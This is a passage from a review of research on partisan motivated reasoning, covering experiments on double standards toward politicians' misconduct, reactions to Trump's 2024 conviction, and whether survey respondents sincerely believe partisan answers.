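| Republicans | Democrats 72.4 | Republicans 71.6 | −0.9 |

Participants were strongly biased against their opponents but showed little bias in favour of their own side. This fits Hebbar and Langbort's assumption that people find it harder to think well of their opponents than to think badly of their own side. But participants may have guessed low in general. If all their guesses were about 4 points too low, correcting for this would leave a similar amount of bias for both groups.

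These guesses may also be honest, because a Democrat may have met more well-informed Democrats than well-informed Republicans. Participants' responses to the messages that followed are better evidence. In the 2019 replication, participants were significantly more likely to trust a message that favoured their own party's performance. Honest differences in experience do not predict this, because the message was relative to each person's own guess. This result is the closest Thaler's experiment comes to testing beliefs about group members, although it concerns ordinary partisans' knowledge rather than politicians' honesty.

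Participants also wanted to think well of themselves. In the replication, they thought messages saying they had outperformed others were 8 points more likely to be true than messages saying the opposite. People who think well of themselves could come to think well of their group as a result, even if they have no wish to flatter it.

*Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2019) develops this idea by modelling a person who is overconfident about their own ability but otherwise draws sensible conclusions from what they see. Suppose a woman's ability and her success at work both score 60, but she thinks her ability is 70. She may explain the missing 10 points by concluding that employers discriminate against her group. If another member of the group also has a success score of 60, she adds the same 10 points and rates that person's ability at 70. She does not add them for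 an outsider with the same success, and may subtract some if she thinks outsiders benefit from the discrimination.

A party activist who has been passed over for jobs or ignored by the press could come to admire fellow members in the same way. This would explain why partisans already think highly of their own side when an experiment begins. It would not alone explain why they trust a message that favours their side but carries no information, because the median already includes the overconfident person's opinion. It also does not easily account for groups formed at random an hour earlier, whose members have no shared record of success or failure to explain.

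### Asking people how they would change their minds

Thaler's messages come from a source that either always lies or always tells the truth, which is rarely the case for ordinary news. With ordinary facts, a researcher does not know how far an honest person should change their beliefs. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tried to find out by asking people.

The study surveyed 2,000 Americans on issues such as climate change, policing and taxes. On each issue, some participants learned a relevant fact, such as NASA's finding that 19 of the previous 20 years had been the hottest on record, and then gave their opinion. Others said what their opinion would be if the fact were true, without learning whether it was. A control group just gave an opinion.

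People who imagined the fact was true reported opinions clearly different from the control group's, while the opinions of people who learned it was true were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The difference between those who imagined and those who learned came mainly from facts that did not suit the participant's politics. Lilley and Wheaton conclude that people like to see themselves as open-minded but do not change their minds when they learn the facts.

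At the end of the survey, participants who had answered hypothetically learned the true fact and gave their real opinions. They mostly kept to their hypothetical answers, but on closely related questions they resisted the fact as much as before. A week later, some of the resistance had returned on the original question too. This is hard to explain if the participants had found the fact irrelevant.

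Honest doubt could still explain part of the gap. Someone who imagines that a fact is true has no reason to question it, but someone who reads it in a survey may wonder whether the researchers got it right. Unwelcome facts are also often surprising, so honest people would doubt them more. The hypothetical questions also gave each participant three different values of the same number, which may have encouraged them to give three different opinions. Lilley and Wheaton therefore provide good evidence that people overestimate how much facts will move them, but weaker evidence that party loyalty is the reason.

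### Does it matter when people learn which side they are on?

Little and Nunnari vary the order in which people see real political information. The order should not affect an honest reader's final belief, so the researchers don't need to know how persuasive the information should be. In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six measures from recent state ballots, such as a Colorado proposal to let voters rank candidates. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show politicians from either party supporting it. Participants also read a reason for or against the measure.

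The familiar signs of bias all appeared. Participants rated reasons that agreed with their initial opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than reasons that disagreed with it. Support for a measure was about 12 points higher when their own party's politicians backed it and the other party's opposed it than when the positions were reversed. A reason in favour raised support by only about 5 points compared with a reason against. But endorsements had no more effect when they came before the reason than when they came after. Their estimated effect was 0.8 points smaller when they came first, and the data make it unlikely that the true effect was more than about 1 point larger. Participants were also no better at remembering reasons that suited their party.

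Party endorsements may therefore persuade people because they are informative. A voter who generally agrees with the Democrats learns something about an unfamiliar measure by seeing which Democrats support it. The study provides no evidence that the endorsement also made people read the arguments unfairly.

The second study, also with 1,500 people, replaced party endorsements with a writing task. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against each of three measures, and offered a bonus for persuasive writing. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and the rest learned it afterwards. People who argued in favour ended up more supportive than people who argued against, by about 7 points if they learned their side after reading and by nearly 12 points if they learned it before.

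About half of the extra effect appeared while participants were reading, before they wrote anything. Those who knew their side were also more likely to use information that helped their case. This supports Williams's view that people become biased when they have a case to argue. It is less clear that they wanted to believe the case. Someone preparing an argument has a practical reason to focus on useful material and may be persuaded by what they study most closely. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists, who argue for a living, may be more biased than ordinary voters, but they did not test this.

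Their result and Thaler's do not necessarily conflict. Thaler chose topics on which the parties had fought for years, while few people take pride in how Colorado counts its votes. A ballot measure with supporters and opponents among both parties' politicians was unlikely to embarrass either party. The bribery story might provoke bias even though the ballot measures did not.

The order test also misses motivated reasoning when wishes affect only people's starting beliefs, as Little explains in a 2025 article in *Political Behavior*. If people then update honestly, the order of information makes no difference. Little and Nunnari consider this form of motivated reasoning almost impossible to detect, but also less harmful, since enough shared evidence should eventually bring people to agree. People may never get that much evidence about an obscure politician who appears in the news once.

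### Changing the motive itself

A more direct approach is to give some people a stronger motive and see whether their beliefs change. Mayraz and Qiao did this with money, but that cannot show whether partisans get pride or friendship from their beliefs. Reminding people of their party does not isolate the motive, because it can bring political facts to mind as well as loyalty.

Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* describes an experiment on two possible sources of the identity payoff: the need for self-esteem and the need to belong. More than 2,000 Americans answered a first survey. About a week later, some heard that they had done well or badly on it, and others heard that their answers were similar to or different from most people's. The feedback was made up, and Merola told participants so at the end.

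Participants then played a learning game for money. In five rounds, they received sometimes inaccurate signals about unemployment under Joe Biden and Donald Trump, where the truth was awkward for Democrats. The other five rounds were about the government deficit under Trump and Obama, where the truth was awkward for Republicans. If partisans use political beliefs to feel better about themselves, people whose self-esteem has just suffered should resist the awkward signals more. If partisans use these beliefs to fit in, people who have just learned that they are unusual should resist the signals more. Merola's conference abstract does not report the results.

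The feedback may also be informative, however. People who hear that they did badly on a survey, or that most others disagree with them, have an honest reason to doubt their own knowledge and rely more on the signals in the game. That doubt should make them respond more to every signal, whether or not it suits their party, whereas partisans who are hurt by the feedback and want reassurance should respond more to welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones.

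## How differently do partisans judge the same act by each side's politicians?

An experimenter can test for a double standard by writing a news story about a politician's misconduct, changing only the politician's party between two versions, and randomly assigning each person to read one. Because the assignment is random, any difference in how the two groups judge the politician must come from the party label.

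The party label could have changed people's judgments through their prior beliefs rather than their wishes. Suppose a voter honestly thinks that 20% of their own party's mayors take bribes and 40% of the rival party's do. A bribery story with a likelihood ratio of 3 then raises the voter's probability of guilt to 43% for a mayor from their own party and 67% for one from the rival party. This 24-point gap comes entirely from the voter's priors.

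Prior beliefs about guilt matter much less if the experimenter tells participants that the mayor took the money and asks only how bad that was. Several of the best-known experiments use this design, so the objection about priors applies less to them, but they also provide less evidence about whether loyalty changes what people think happened.

### Denying, excusing and voting anyway

A supporter of a politician accused of taking a bribe can stay loyal by denying that it happened. Another may accept that it happened but excuse it, perhaps by saying that the sum was small or that everyone in politics does the same. A third may agree that it happened and was wrong, but vote for the politician anyway.

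Only denying what an ally did involves a belief about the facts that could be false. Partisans who excuse an ally for something they would condemn in an opponent are being unfair, but they can do so while knowing exactly what both politicians did. Voting for a corrupt ally may not be unfair. If a voter counts dishonesty in office as a loss of 3 points and the party's policies as a gain of 10, a corrupt ally is a better choice than an honest opponent.

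The reader in Hebbar and Langbort's model has to decide whether a politician is corrupt, so the model is about denying corruption. A poll showing that supporters kept backing a disgraced politician is weak evidence for the model unless the pollsters also asked them what they think the politician did.

### One offence, two parties

In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Anduiza, Muñoz and Gallego Dobón (2013) asked people in Spain to judge a hypothetical case of corruption involving a politician from their own party, its main rival or an unnamed party. Respondents thought the offence less serious when the politician was from their own party than when he or she was from the rival party.

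Anduiza's own summary of the research, UABDivulga's *Double Standards in Tolerance towards Corruption* (2014), adds that the gap was much larger among supporters of the conservative Popular Party than among Socialist supporters, and that it disappeared among people with medium to high political knowledge. In Kahan and colleagues' test with a table of gun-control figures, by contrast, the people who were best with numbers were the most divided. However, people needed skill to find support for their side in that table, while excusing a bribe takes no special skill. Knowledgeable people may also be quicker to realise that excusing an ally looks bad.

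The Spanish case was only an allegation, so some respondents may have called it less serious because they doubted it was true. An American experiment, reported in *Voters' Partisan Responses to Politicians' Immoral Behavior* (Walter and Redlawsk, 2019), avoided this problem by describing the act as something the politician had done. In August 2017, 2,026 people each read one short story about an invented politician who violated one of five moral principles: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, or sanctity (purity). The politician was a Republican, a Democrat or someone with no stated party. Participants then rated how strongly they felt six negative emotions, including anger, disgust and contempt. Walter and Redlawsk combined these ratings into a scale from 0 to 30.

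The table shows how much more negatively Republican voters reacted than Democratic voters, among people who attached less importance to the principle in question. A negative number means that Democrats reacted more negatively.

| Principle violated | Republican politician | No party given | Democratic politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −6.4 | −2.6 | 3.4 |
| Fairness | −6.4 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Loyalty | −3.9 | −1.6 | 4.4 |
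| Authority | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Sanctity | −3.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

On four of the five principles, each party's voters reacted more strongly to the other party's politician. The middle column, where the politician had no party, is the baseline for the other two. Democrats reacted 6.4 points more strongly than Republicans to a Republican who violated the principle of care, but they also reacted 2.6 points more strongly when the politician had no party. Those 2.6 points therefore reflect a difference in how much the act itself upset each group rather than a double standard. Voters reacted less strongly to the story about authority than to the others, whichever party the politician belonged to.

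Party labels also seem to have made people's own principles matter less. When the politician had no party, Republicans who cared a lot about sanctity reacted 3.5 points more strongly to a violation of it than Republicans who cared less. The difference among Democrats was 2.2 points. These differences almost vanished when the politician belonged to either party. People's principles also mattered less for violations of care when the politician had a party, but they still made some difference.

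The stories left no doubt about what the politician had done, so these reactions are closer to excusing than to denial. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with the misconduct, because a Republican may feel some contempt when reading about any Democrat. Walter and Redlawsk did not include a story about a politician who behaved well for comparison.

Experiments that use invented politicians may also understate partisan bias. Pierce Ekstrom, who ran a similar experiment on scandals, told the psychology news site PsyPost that voters have little reason to feel strongly about a fictitious politician. He expects the bias to be worse for prominent politicians whom partisans already love or hate.

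### What people think leaders are after

Beliefs about motives fall somewhere between denying that a politician did something and excusing it. Suppose everyone accepts that a mayor gave a building contract to a firm without inviting other bids. A supporter may think the mayor wanted to finish the project quickly, while an opponent thinks the mayor wanted a bribe. At most one of them is right about the mayor's main reason, so they disagree about a fact, but nobody can easily check it.

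In two field studies, Arieli, Amit and Mentser (*Identity-motivated reasoning*) found that people tended to think leaders on their own side acted for the good of the country and leaders on the other side acted for themselves. People also trusted their own side's leaders more and were happier to have them represent the country abroad.

This fits Williams's picture of partisans as press secretaries. But many people presumably support the leaders they think are public-spirited, so their beliefs about motives could cause their loyalty. To rule this out, an experimenter could describe one decision by an unknown mayor, vary the mayor's party and ask participants why the mayor made it. Even then, a voter with honest doubts about the other party would have some reason to suspect its mayors.

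### Doubting the charge or accepting the trade-off

If supporters keep voting for an accused ally because they don't believe the accusation, the ally should lose votes when the accusation is more credible. If they believe it but think the ally is worth having anyway, the ally's record in office should matter more. *Why do voters forgive corrupt mayors?* (Muñoz, Anduiza and Gallego, 2016) tested both ideas in an online survey of 1,500 people in Catalonia in April 2012.

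Respondents read that a judge had accused a mayor from their own party of corruption. The town had ordered a park, without inviting bids, from a company that had allegedly paid bribes to party officials. Within a year, the budget had risen from 4.5 million to 9.5 million. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to vote for this mayor in their own town, from 0 (never) to 10 (certainly).

In one experiment, the party either defended the mayor and accused the opposition of inventing the story, or said that the mayor had betrayed its trust. Average willingness to vote for the mayor was 2.1 with the party's defence and 1.1 without it. In another experiment, the mayor had either attracted investment and cut taxes, or failed to attract investment and raised taxes. Average willingness to vote was 2.3 for the successful mayor and 0.9 for the unsuccessful one.

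Muñoz and colleagues conclude that voters respond both to doubts about an accusation and to a politician's achievements. The experiments don't completely separate these two effects, because a supporter might think a competent mayor is less likely to be corrupt. Respondents said whether they would vote for the mayor and, as an attention check, whether the party had accepted the accusation, but not whether they thought the mayor was guilty.

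Supporters who want their friends' approval or argue the party's case would be expected to withdraw their support when the party turned on the mayor, as they did. But truth-seeking voters would do the same, because a party has strong reasons to protect its own mayor, so its decision to turn on one is good evidence of guilt.

Another experiment tested whether people forgive a corrupt ally because they think all the parties are corrupt. Some respondents read that the town's two previous mayors, both from opposition parties, had been involved in corruption, and others read that both had been clean. Which version they read made almost no difference to their votes. But 70% of those who read that the previous mayors were clean still said corruption in the town affected several parties, so the story had not changed their beliefs enough to test the idea.

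*In-group loyalty and the punishment of corruption* (Solaz, De Vries and de Geus, 2019) examines reactions to a real corruption scandal in Spain's ruling party. The news broke during a survey, allowing a comparison between people who had been exposed to the scandal and people who had not. Exposure reduced support for the government, but less among people who identified with the ruling party. Since the outcome measured was support, this smaller drop could reflect denial, excuses or a preference for the party's policies.

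Solaz and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which they randomly assigned candidates to artificial groups and participants gained nothing useful from having a member of their own group win. Participants still supported corrupt candidates from their own group, and gave up money to do so. Tajfel and Turner described similar sacrifices in their experiments on dividing money. Loyalty can apparently protect a corrupt politician even when supporters have no false beliefs about the politician.

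### Donald Trump before and after the verdict

On 30 May 2024, a New York jury convicted Donald Trump of 34 felonies for falsifying business records to conceal hush money paid to Stormy Daniels, a pornographic film actress. Pollsters had been asking about the case for more than a year, so their surveys give some idea of how his supporters reacted.

The best evidence comes from people who were surveyed both before and after the verdict in Trump's trial. According to CBS News' *Views of Trump trial unchanged following verdict*, 989 of the 1,402 people surveyed in mid-May answered again in the days after the trial. Nine in ten of those who had thought Trump guilty said the jury was right, and the same proportion of those who had thought him not guilty said it was wrong. A Marquette Law School (2024) poll of 1,005 adults found equally little change nationally. In June, 54% thought Trump was guilty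 as charged, the same share that had said in May that he had done something illegal. His favourability rating was 41% in both months.

The polling company YouGov found that just 23% of people had expected a conviction a few days before the verdict, so a Bayesian who respected the jury should have learned something from it. But a yes-or-no poll question can miss a change in belief. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that Trump was guilty and gave the verdict a likelihood ratio of 3 would have moved to 25%, and would still have told a pollster that the jury was wrong. Most Republicans also thought the judge, jury and prosecution were biased against Trump, so they may sincerely have given the verdict a likelihood ratio close to 1.

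Distrust of the jury would not explain beliefs that moved the wrong way. YouGov found that Republicans were less likely to believe the main allegations after the conviction than when Trump first appeared in court a year earlier. Other answers also changed in his favour:

| Response | What Republicans thought | Change in percentage points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying | Trump probably or definitely directed the payments | −11 | A year earlier |
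| Excusing | It should be illegal to buy silence that may affect an election | −14 | A year earlier |
| Excusing | Buying such silence is immoral | −11 | A year earlier |
| Excusing | Being a criminal is one of the three worst traits in a president | −15 (34% to 19%) | February 2024 |
| Voting anyway | They would vote for a convicted felon in some circumstances | +25 (49% to 74%) | A few months earlier |
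| Voting anyway | Trump should be allowed to serve if convicted in this case | +27 (51% to 78%) | A year earlier |

Republicans' views changed most on what should follow from a conviction. Fewer changed their minds about what Trump had done, perhaps because many had never believed the allegations. After the verdict, 14% of Republicans thought he had committed the crimes, and two thirds thought he had not.

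These figures have weaknesses that the CBS News survey does not. YouGov polled different people each time, and some who believed the allegations may have stopped calling themselves Republicans, as Shayo's model implies. Some of the polls were also a year apart, so the news and argument in between may have caused the changes, rather than the verdict. Some respondents may also have answered to show loyalty.

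YouGov asked about hush money in general terms, without mentioning Trump. A Republican who decided that such payments should be legal would have adopted a convenient principle, but would be applying a double standard only if they still wanted to prosecute a Democrat for the same thing. Democrats also became less likely to say that it should be illegal to have sex with a porn star or cheat on one's wife, although they became more likely to call most of the acts YouGov asked about immoral.

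In the CBS News survey, six in ten of those who thought the verdict against Trump was wrong also said that the crimes were "not at all serious". They may have been collecting every argument that helped Trump, since the seriousness of the crimes doesn't matter if he was innocent. But it is also consistent to think that someone did not commit a crime and that the crime is a minor one.

A politician's own defence can move supporters from denying an act towards excusing it. In an experiment on rhetoric about Trump's prosecution, described by PsyPost, reading Trump's side made his supporters slightly more likely to believe the prosecution's factual claims. This may be because Trump conceded some of the facts, such as having the documents at issue, and attacked the prosecutors' motives instead. His supporters could then hold more accurate beliefs about what he had done without thinking any worse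 of him.

### Defending one's own side or condemning the other

People may judge allies and opponents differently because they are lenient towards allies, harsh towards opponents, or both. Hebbar and Langbort assume that the harshness is at least as strong as the leniency. To test this, researchers need to know how people judge someone who belongs to neither side.

Walter and Redlawsk included politicians without a party as a comparison. On the story about care, both parties' voters reacted to this politician less strongly than to a rival but more strongly than to an ally, which suggests some leniency towards allies and some harshness towards rivals. A study they cite, by Blais, Gidengil and Kilibarda (2017), points to leniency. It found that partisans thought their own party less corrupt than non-partisans did, but did not necessarily think other parties more corrupt. Thaler's participants,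 by contrast, seemed to be more harsh on the other party than lenient towards their own.

Readers may guess the party of a politician whose party isn't named, so an unlabelled politician is not necessarily a neutral baseline. Suppose a voter's negative reaction to some offence is 10 points for an ally and 16 for an opponent. If the story doesn't name the party and the voter assumes an 80% chance that the culprit is an opponent, the reaction will be 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 10 = 14.8. An experimenter who treats this reaction as neutral would conclude that the voter is lenient to allies by 4.8 points and harsh to opponents by only 1.2. If the voter had assumed a 20% chance instead, the two figures would be swapped. Partisans who expect the worst of the other side will probably guess that an unnamed culprit belongs to it, so such experiments may exaggerate leniency and understate harshness. Asking readers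 which party they had in mind would show how serious the problem is.

Park, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Partisan Social Identity in the 2024 Presidential Election*, compared reactions to Trump's conviction and that of Hunter Biden, President Joe Biden's son, whom another jury convicted in 2024 of buying a gun illegally. According to Dolan (2026), in *Donald Trump and Hunter Biden convictions shed light on the mental gymnastics*, 231 students at a university in the American South read a factual 219-word article about each case. After each article, they listed reasons why the conviction should and should not count against the politician.

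Republicans thought of more reasons to excuse Trump, and Democrats thought of more reasons to hold his conviction against him. The pattern reversed for Hunter Biden, but students without a party also listed many criticisms of him. The partisan gap in his case may therefore be due more to Democrats' reluctance to criticise him than to unusual hostility among Republicans.

Students who listed more excuses were also more likely to call the prosecution politically motivated. The excuses may have convinced them, or they may have found excuses easily because they already held this view. Party loyalty predicted the same view even after Park and colleagues controlled for the reasons students listed, so some students may have dismissed the charges without needing an argument.

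Party loyalty had limits in Hunter Biden's case. About half of Democrats thought he should go to prison, according to AP-NORC's *About half believe Trump should serve prison time for his felony conviction* (2024), a June 2024 poll of 1,088 adults. He held no office and was not running for one, so Democrats could condemn him with little harm to their party.

### Are the left and the right equally biased?

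The broadest comparison is a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues (2019), which pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In these experiments, people judged matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. Both liberals and conservatives judged the information more favourably when it suited their politics, with average correlations of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Each correlation corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between judgements of welcome and unwelcome information, and the difference between the two groups is negligible.

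In *False Equivalence* (2019), Jonathan Baron and John Jost dispute this conclusion. They point out that most of the experimenters were not looking for differences between left and right, and chose topics and materials in ways that would tend to hide them. They also object that different prior beliefs could justify the different responses. This is a good reason to doubt that the experiments measured bias at all, but it applies to both sides, so it does not show that conservatives are more biased. Baron and Jost rely on other research for that claim, including evidence that liberals tend to reason more carefully.

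Experiments on politicians' misconduct don't settle the matter. Across all of Walter and Redlawsk's stories, Democrats reacted about 1.2 points more negatively than independents, while Republicans reacted about as much as independents did. This makes Democrats stricter, but a strict person can still apply the same standard to everyone. The evidence on bias is how voters' reactions changed with the politician's party, compared with the reactions of everyone else:

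| Politician's party | Republican voters | Democratic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| The other | +3.1 | +2.0 |

The experiment shows a similar double standard in both parties. Walter and Redlawsk write that Democrats seemed more condemning of rivals, but their estimates suggest Republicans were. Given the margins of error, the difference between 3.1 and 2.0 could easily be due to chance.

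Redlawsk and Walter later studied how much voters want to punish politicians for immoral behaviour. According to PsyPost, Republicans and Democrats differed, and Republicans were lenient towards members of their own party. This finding and the larger gap among Popular Party supporters in Spain could mean that right-wing voters are more forgiving of their own politicians.

People may also be more forgiving when their party is in trouble. Anduiza suggests that real corruption cases may have strengthened the double standard among Popular Party supporters, whose party was then facing a major scandal. Walter and Redlawsk wonder whether repeated accusations against Trump had made Republicans less sensitive to misconduct by politicians in general. During the Lewinsky scandal in 1998, Democrats had a president to defend. Fischle (2000), cited by Walter and Redlawsk, found that people's earlier feelings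 about Clinton influenced how they responded to the scandal.

Repeating one experiment in the same country before and after a scandal on the left, and again around one on the right, would help show whether the difference in leniency comes from ideology or from having a leader to defend. Conservatives should be more lenient whichever side has the scandal if ideology is the cause, whereas the side with the scandal should be more lenient if the cause is having a leader to defend.

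## Do people believe what they tell pollsters about politicians?

Surveys find party gaps in how people judge politicians' misconduct, but they record only what people say. A supporter may privately think the politician in the bribery story is guilty and still tell a pollster that the charge is a smear. Political scientists call this expressive responding. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) defines it as misrepresenting a belief to convey a partisan sentiment.

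It matters for models of identity payoffs because a reward for saying something is not a reward for believing it, yet the two can produce the same survey answers. Suppose a supporter thinks the loyal answer has a probability q of being right. The survey pays m for a right answer, and the supporter gets e from giving the loyal answer, right or wrong. The supporter gives it if:

m × q + e ≥ m × (1 − q)

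This means that q must be at least ½(1 − e/m), where m is the accuracy weight and e is the identity loss, which is Hebbar and Langbort's standard for clearing an ally. A yes-or-no answer therefore can't show whether supporters are deceiving themselves or the pollster. Their later behaviour can, because a supporter who deceived only the pollster can still vote the politician out.

If m is $1 and e is 50 cents, the threshold is 25%. A supporter who thinks the loyal answer has a 20% chance of being right will choose the other answer, because it is worth 80 cents to them and the loyal one is worth 70 cents. A supporter who thinks the chance is 40% will still choose the loyal answer, although they think it is probably wrong. Paying for correct answers can therefore expose some insincere answers and miss others.

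### Paying for correct answers

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried this in two national surveys while George W. Bush was president. In 2004, 618 Americans answered five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and a random subset earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people answered a similar set. A third of them could earn $2 per correct answer, and another third read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could. Time limits made it hard to look up the answers.

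Prior and colleagues measured bias by subtracting the share of errors that made a person's party look bad from the share that made it look good. For a Republican, underestimating unemployment was a flattering error. The combined results from both surveys were:

| Answers | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that flattered the person's party | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Errors that embarrassed the person's party | 28.1% | 28.7% |
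| Bias | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |

Paying respondents cut the bias by almost half, though given the margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from nearly nothing to about 10 points. Accuracy rose by only 4 points, and most people still got most questions wrong.

The payments and the appeal mainly affected people who knew a lot about politics, reducing their bias from the highest of any group to no more than anyone else's. Some of the extra bias that other researchers have found among knowledgeable partisans may therefore come from a greater readiness to give the party's answer.

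Half of the 2008 respondents saw questions that mentioned President Bush. Among them, the payments and the appeal were only about half as effective, though the difference could be due to chance. Questions about a politician's honesty have to name the politician, so payment may be less effective at revealing what people think about bribery than what they think about unemployment.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, also paid people for answering "don't know". Suppose a supporter has no idea which of four answers is right. If a correct answer earns $1 and any other response earns nothing, each option is worth 25 cents on average, so the supporter loses nothing by choosing the one that suits the party. If "don't know" earns 30 cents, the supporter will choose it unless giving the answer that suits the party brings more than 5 cents' worth of pleasure.

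Prior and colleagues report that when Bullock and colleagues paid respondents for correct answers, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by slightly more than half, and that it shrank further when they also paid for "don't know". Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often realise it. If so, some of the gap that remains when only correct answers are paid for must come from guessing.

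### Facts the parties are still fighting over

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, ran a similar test on more current disputes. As Dolan (2020) describes it in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, 2,700 people judged claims such as that 40% of American gun sales take place without a background check. Before each judgement, they chose one of five articles on the subject: one from a left-leaning source, one from a right-leaning source, one from specialists and two from mainstream outlets.

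Paying respondents reduced the partisan gap only slightly. According to a Shorenstein Center (2021) summary of a talk by Iyengar, insincere answers inflate the gap "modestly".

Payment had no effect on which articles people chose, and this is stronger evidence that they were sincere. Someone who suspected that a partisan outlet would mislead them had a financial reason to read the specialists instead. Among the 855 participants who let the researchers track their web browsing, the choices also matched the slant of the news they ordinarily read.

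The follow-up, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, surveyed 1,447 partisans in July 2020, first about COVID-19 and then about subjects such as immigrant crime and voter fraud. Some could earn 25 cents or $1 for each correct answer. Among unpaid respondents, the share of correct answers differed between the parties by an average of 29 percentage points on COVID-19 and 32 on the other subjects. Paying 25 cents raised accuracy by 1 point on COVID-19 and 5 on the other subjects, while paying $1 raised it by 3 and 4 points.

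These gains are close to the 4 points Prior and colleagues found. The two teams reached different conclusions partly because Peterson and Iyengar started with a much wider gap, though they also measured it differently.

The accuracy figures put a rough limit on how much of the gap came from insincere answers. If the parties are equally large and all the improvement came from whichever party found the right answer unwelcome, that party's accuracy rose by twice the average. On COVID-19, that is at most 6 points, about a fifth of the 29-point gap. On the other subjects, it is 8 to 10 points, less than a third of the 32-point gap. If both parties improved equally, payment did not narrow the gap.

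In *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, Dolan (2025) also reports evidence that Democrats and Republicans may have really held the different views of the economy they expressed after Donald Trump returned to office.

### The crowd in the photograph

People can make honest mistakes when they answer questions about the economy. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, asked a question that made such mistakes much less likely. Their survey about Trump's 2017 inauguration asked people which president's crowd each photograph showed, and also which photograph had more people in it. The answer to the second question was plainly visible, yet one in seven Trump supporters chose the emptier picture, according to Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*.

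This is hard to explain as a false belief about the photographs. The result shows that some partisans will say something they can see is untrue, though six in seven Trump supporters did not. It doesn't measure how many people misreport their beliefs about bribery. The evidence there is less obvious, so a supporter can sincerely doubt a newspaper story and has less need to lie about it.

The conference poster *Do people lie about their beliefs to express support for their in-group?* points out that Schaffner and Luks had not registered their plans in advance. It reports a preregistered replication that took place more than two years after the original. In *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, Ross and Levy found the same pattern, but weaker. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) notes that Ross and Levy studied mainly Republicans, so the experiment can't show whether Democrats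 would do the same for a president of their own.

PsyPost also describes a study of behaviour outside surveys. It found that many Trump supporters in Florida repeated his claim that voting by mail invites fraud but kept voting by mail, and misreported both what they had done and what they planned to do.

### Did Republicans believe the 2020 election was stolen?

Graham and Yair looked for the same kind of insincerity in answers about Trump's claim that he lost the 2020 election because of fraud. They ran four online surveys between November 2020 and September 2021, with almost 14,000 responses in all, and tried several ways of getting people to say what they really believed.

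The simplest approach was to ask for honesty. Some respondents read a request to set aside their feelings and report what they believed. Others read the same request, plus a statement that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe in order to praise or criticise someone. Neither message made Republicans noticeably less likely to blame fraud.

Another method hid individual answers by asking people only how many statements on a list they agreed with. One group saw four statements, and another saw the same four plus the claim that Joe Biden won only because of fraud. The average count was 1.173 for the shorter list and 1.455 for the longer one, so about 28% of the whole sample must have agreed with the added claim. Among Republicans, the estimate was 52.7%, compared with 55% when Graham and Yair asked directly, but it is too imprecise to rule out a difference of 10 points.

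People might also have said that fraud decided the election in order to express a different complaint. Graham and Yair compare this to a diner who rates the food poorly because the service was terrible and the survey doesn't ask about service. To test this, they let some people first say that electing Biden was a mistake, or that some fraud had occurred. Republicans who had this chance were just as likely as those who didn't to say that fraud had decided the election.

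Graham and Yair offered bets on predictions that Trump's allies were making. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans said Trump would be president on 21 January. When the same people chose a ticket for a $100 draw that would pay only if their prediction came true, 20.9% backed Trump, so about a fifth of those who had predicted he would stay in office changed their answer. In July 2021, they asked about a rumour that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Of the Republicans who answered without a bet, 14.9% said he would, while 14.5% of a separate group backed him in a $500 draw.

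Graham and Yair conclude that nearly all the people who said fraud had decided the election believed it. The bets are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If nearly 5,000 people could win a single $500 prize, a ticket was worth only about 10 cents, and some people may have been happy to give that up to answer loyally. Also, 7.6% of Democrats without a bet and 8.3% of those with one answered that Trump would return. Some may have feared he would, but others were probably clicking carelessly, and careless answers that don't change when money is involved can't be told apart from sincere ones.

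The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), adds a third appeal for honesty and reaches the same conclusion. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet interviewed Americans up to eight times during and after the 2020 election and also concluded that people believe the falsehoods they endorse about it, according to Northwestern University's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*

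### What a payment measures

The simplest interpretation of the payment experiments is that people already know or suspect the right answer and give it when paid to. Khanna and Sood (2017) found support for this with a task like Kahan and colleagues' table of gun-control figures. Some people who gave a wrong answer that suited their politics had understood the figures correctly, and a small payment led them to give the right answer. Participants also recalled the numbers with little bias.

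But payment may also make people think harder. Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and assumes it is high because a Republican is president. That answer is lazy but sincere, and a reward might lead the Democrat to notice that the assumption is weak and make a better guess.

The written appeal in 2008 reduced bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as much as payment did, but the share of correct answers barely moved, from 33.2% to 33.5%. People made fewer errors that flattered their own side and more that embarrassed it. If they had been hiding answers they knew to be right, accuracy should have risen, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest gain. They may instead have distrusted their first guess and leaned the other way.

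The effect of payment is still harder to interpret if, as Caplan argues, people hold comforting false beliefs when being wrong has little consequence for them. Paying for correct answers may lead people to check beliefs they sincerely held, so the partisan gap could shrink even if no one had lied. Kahan's objection that paid answers are the artificial ones would then apply.

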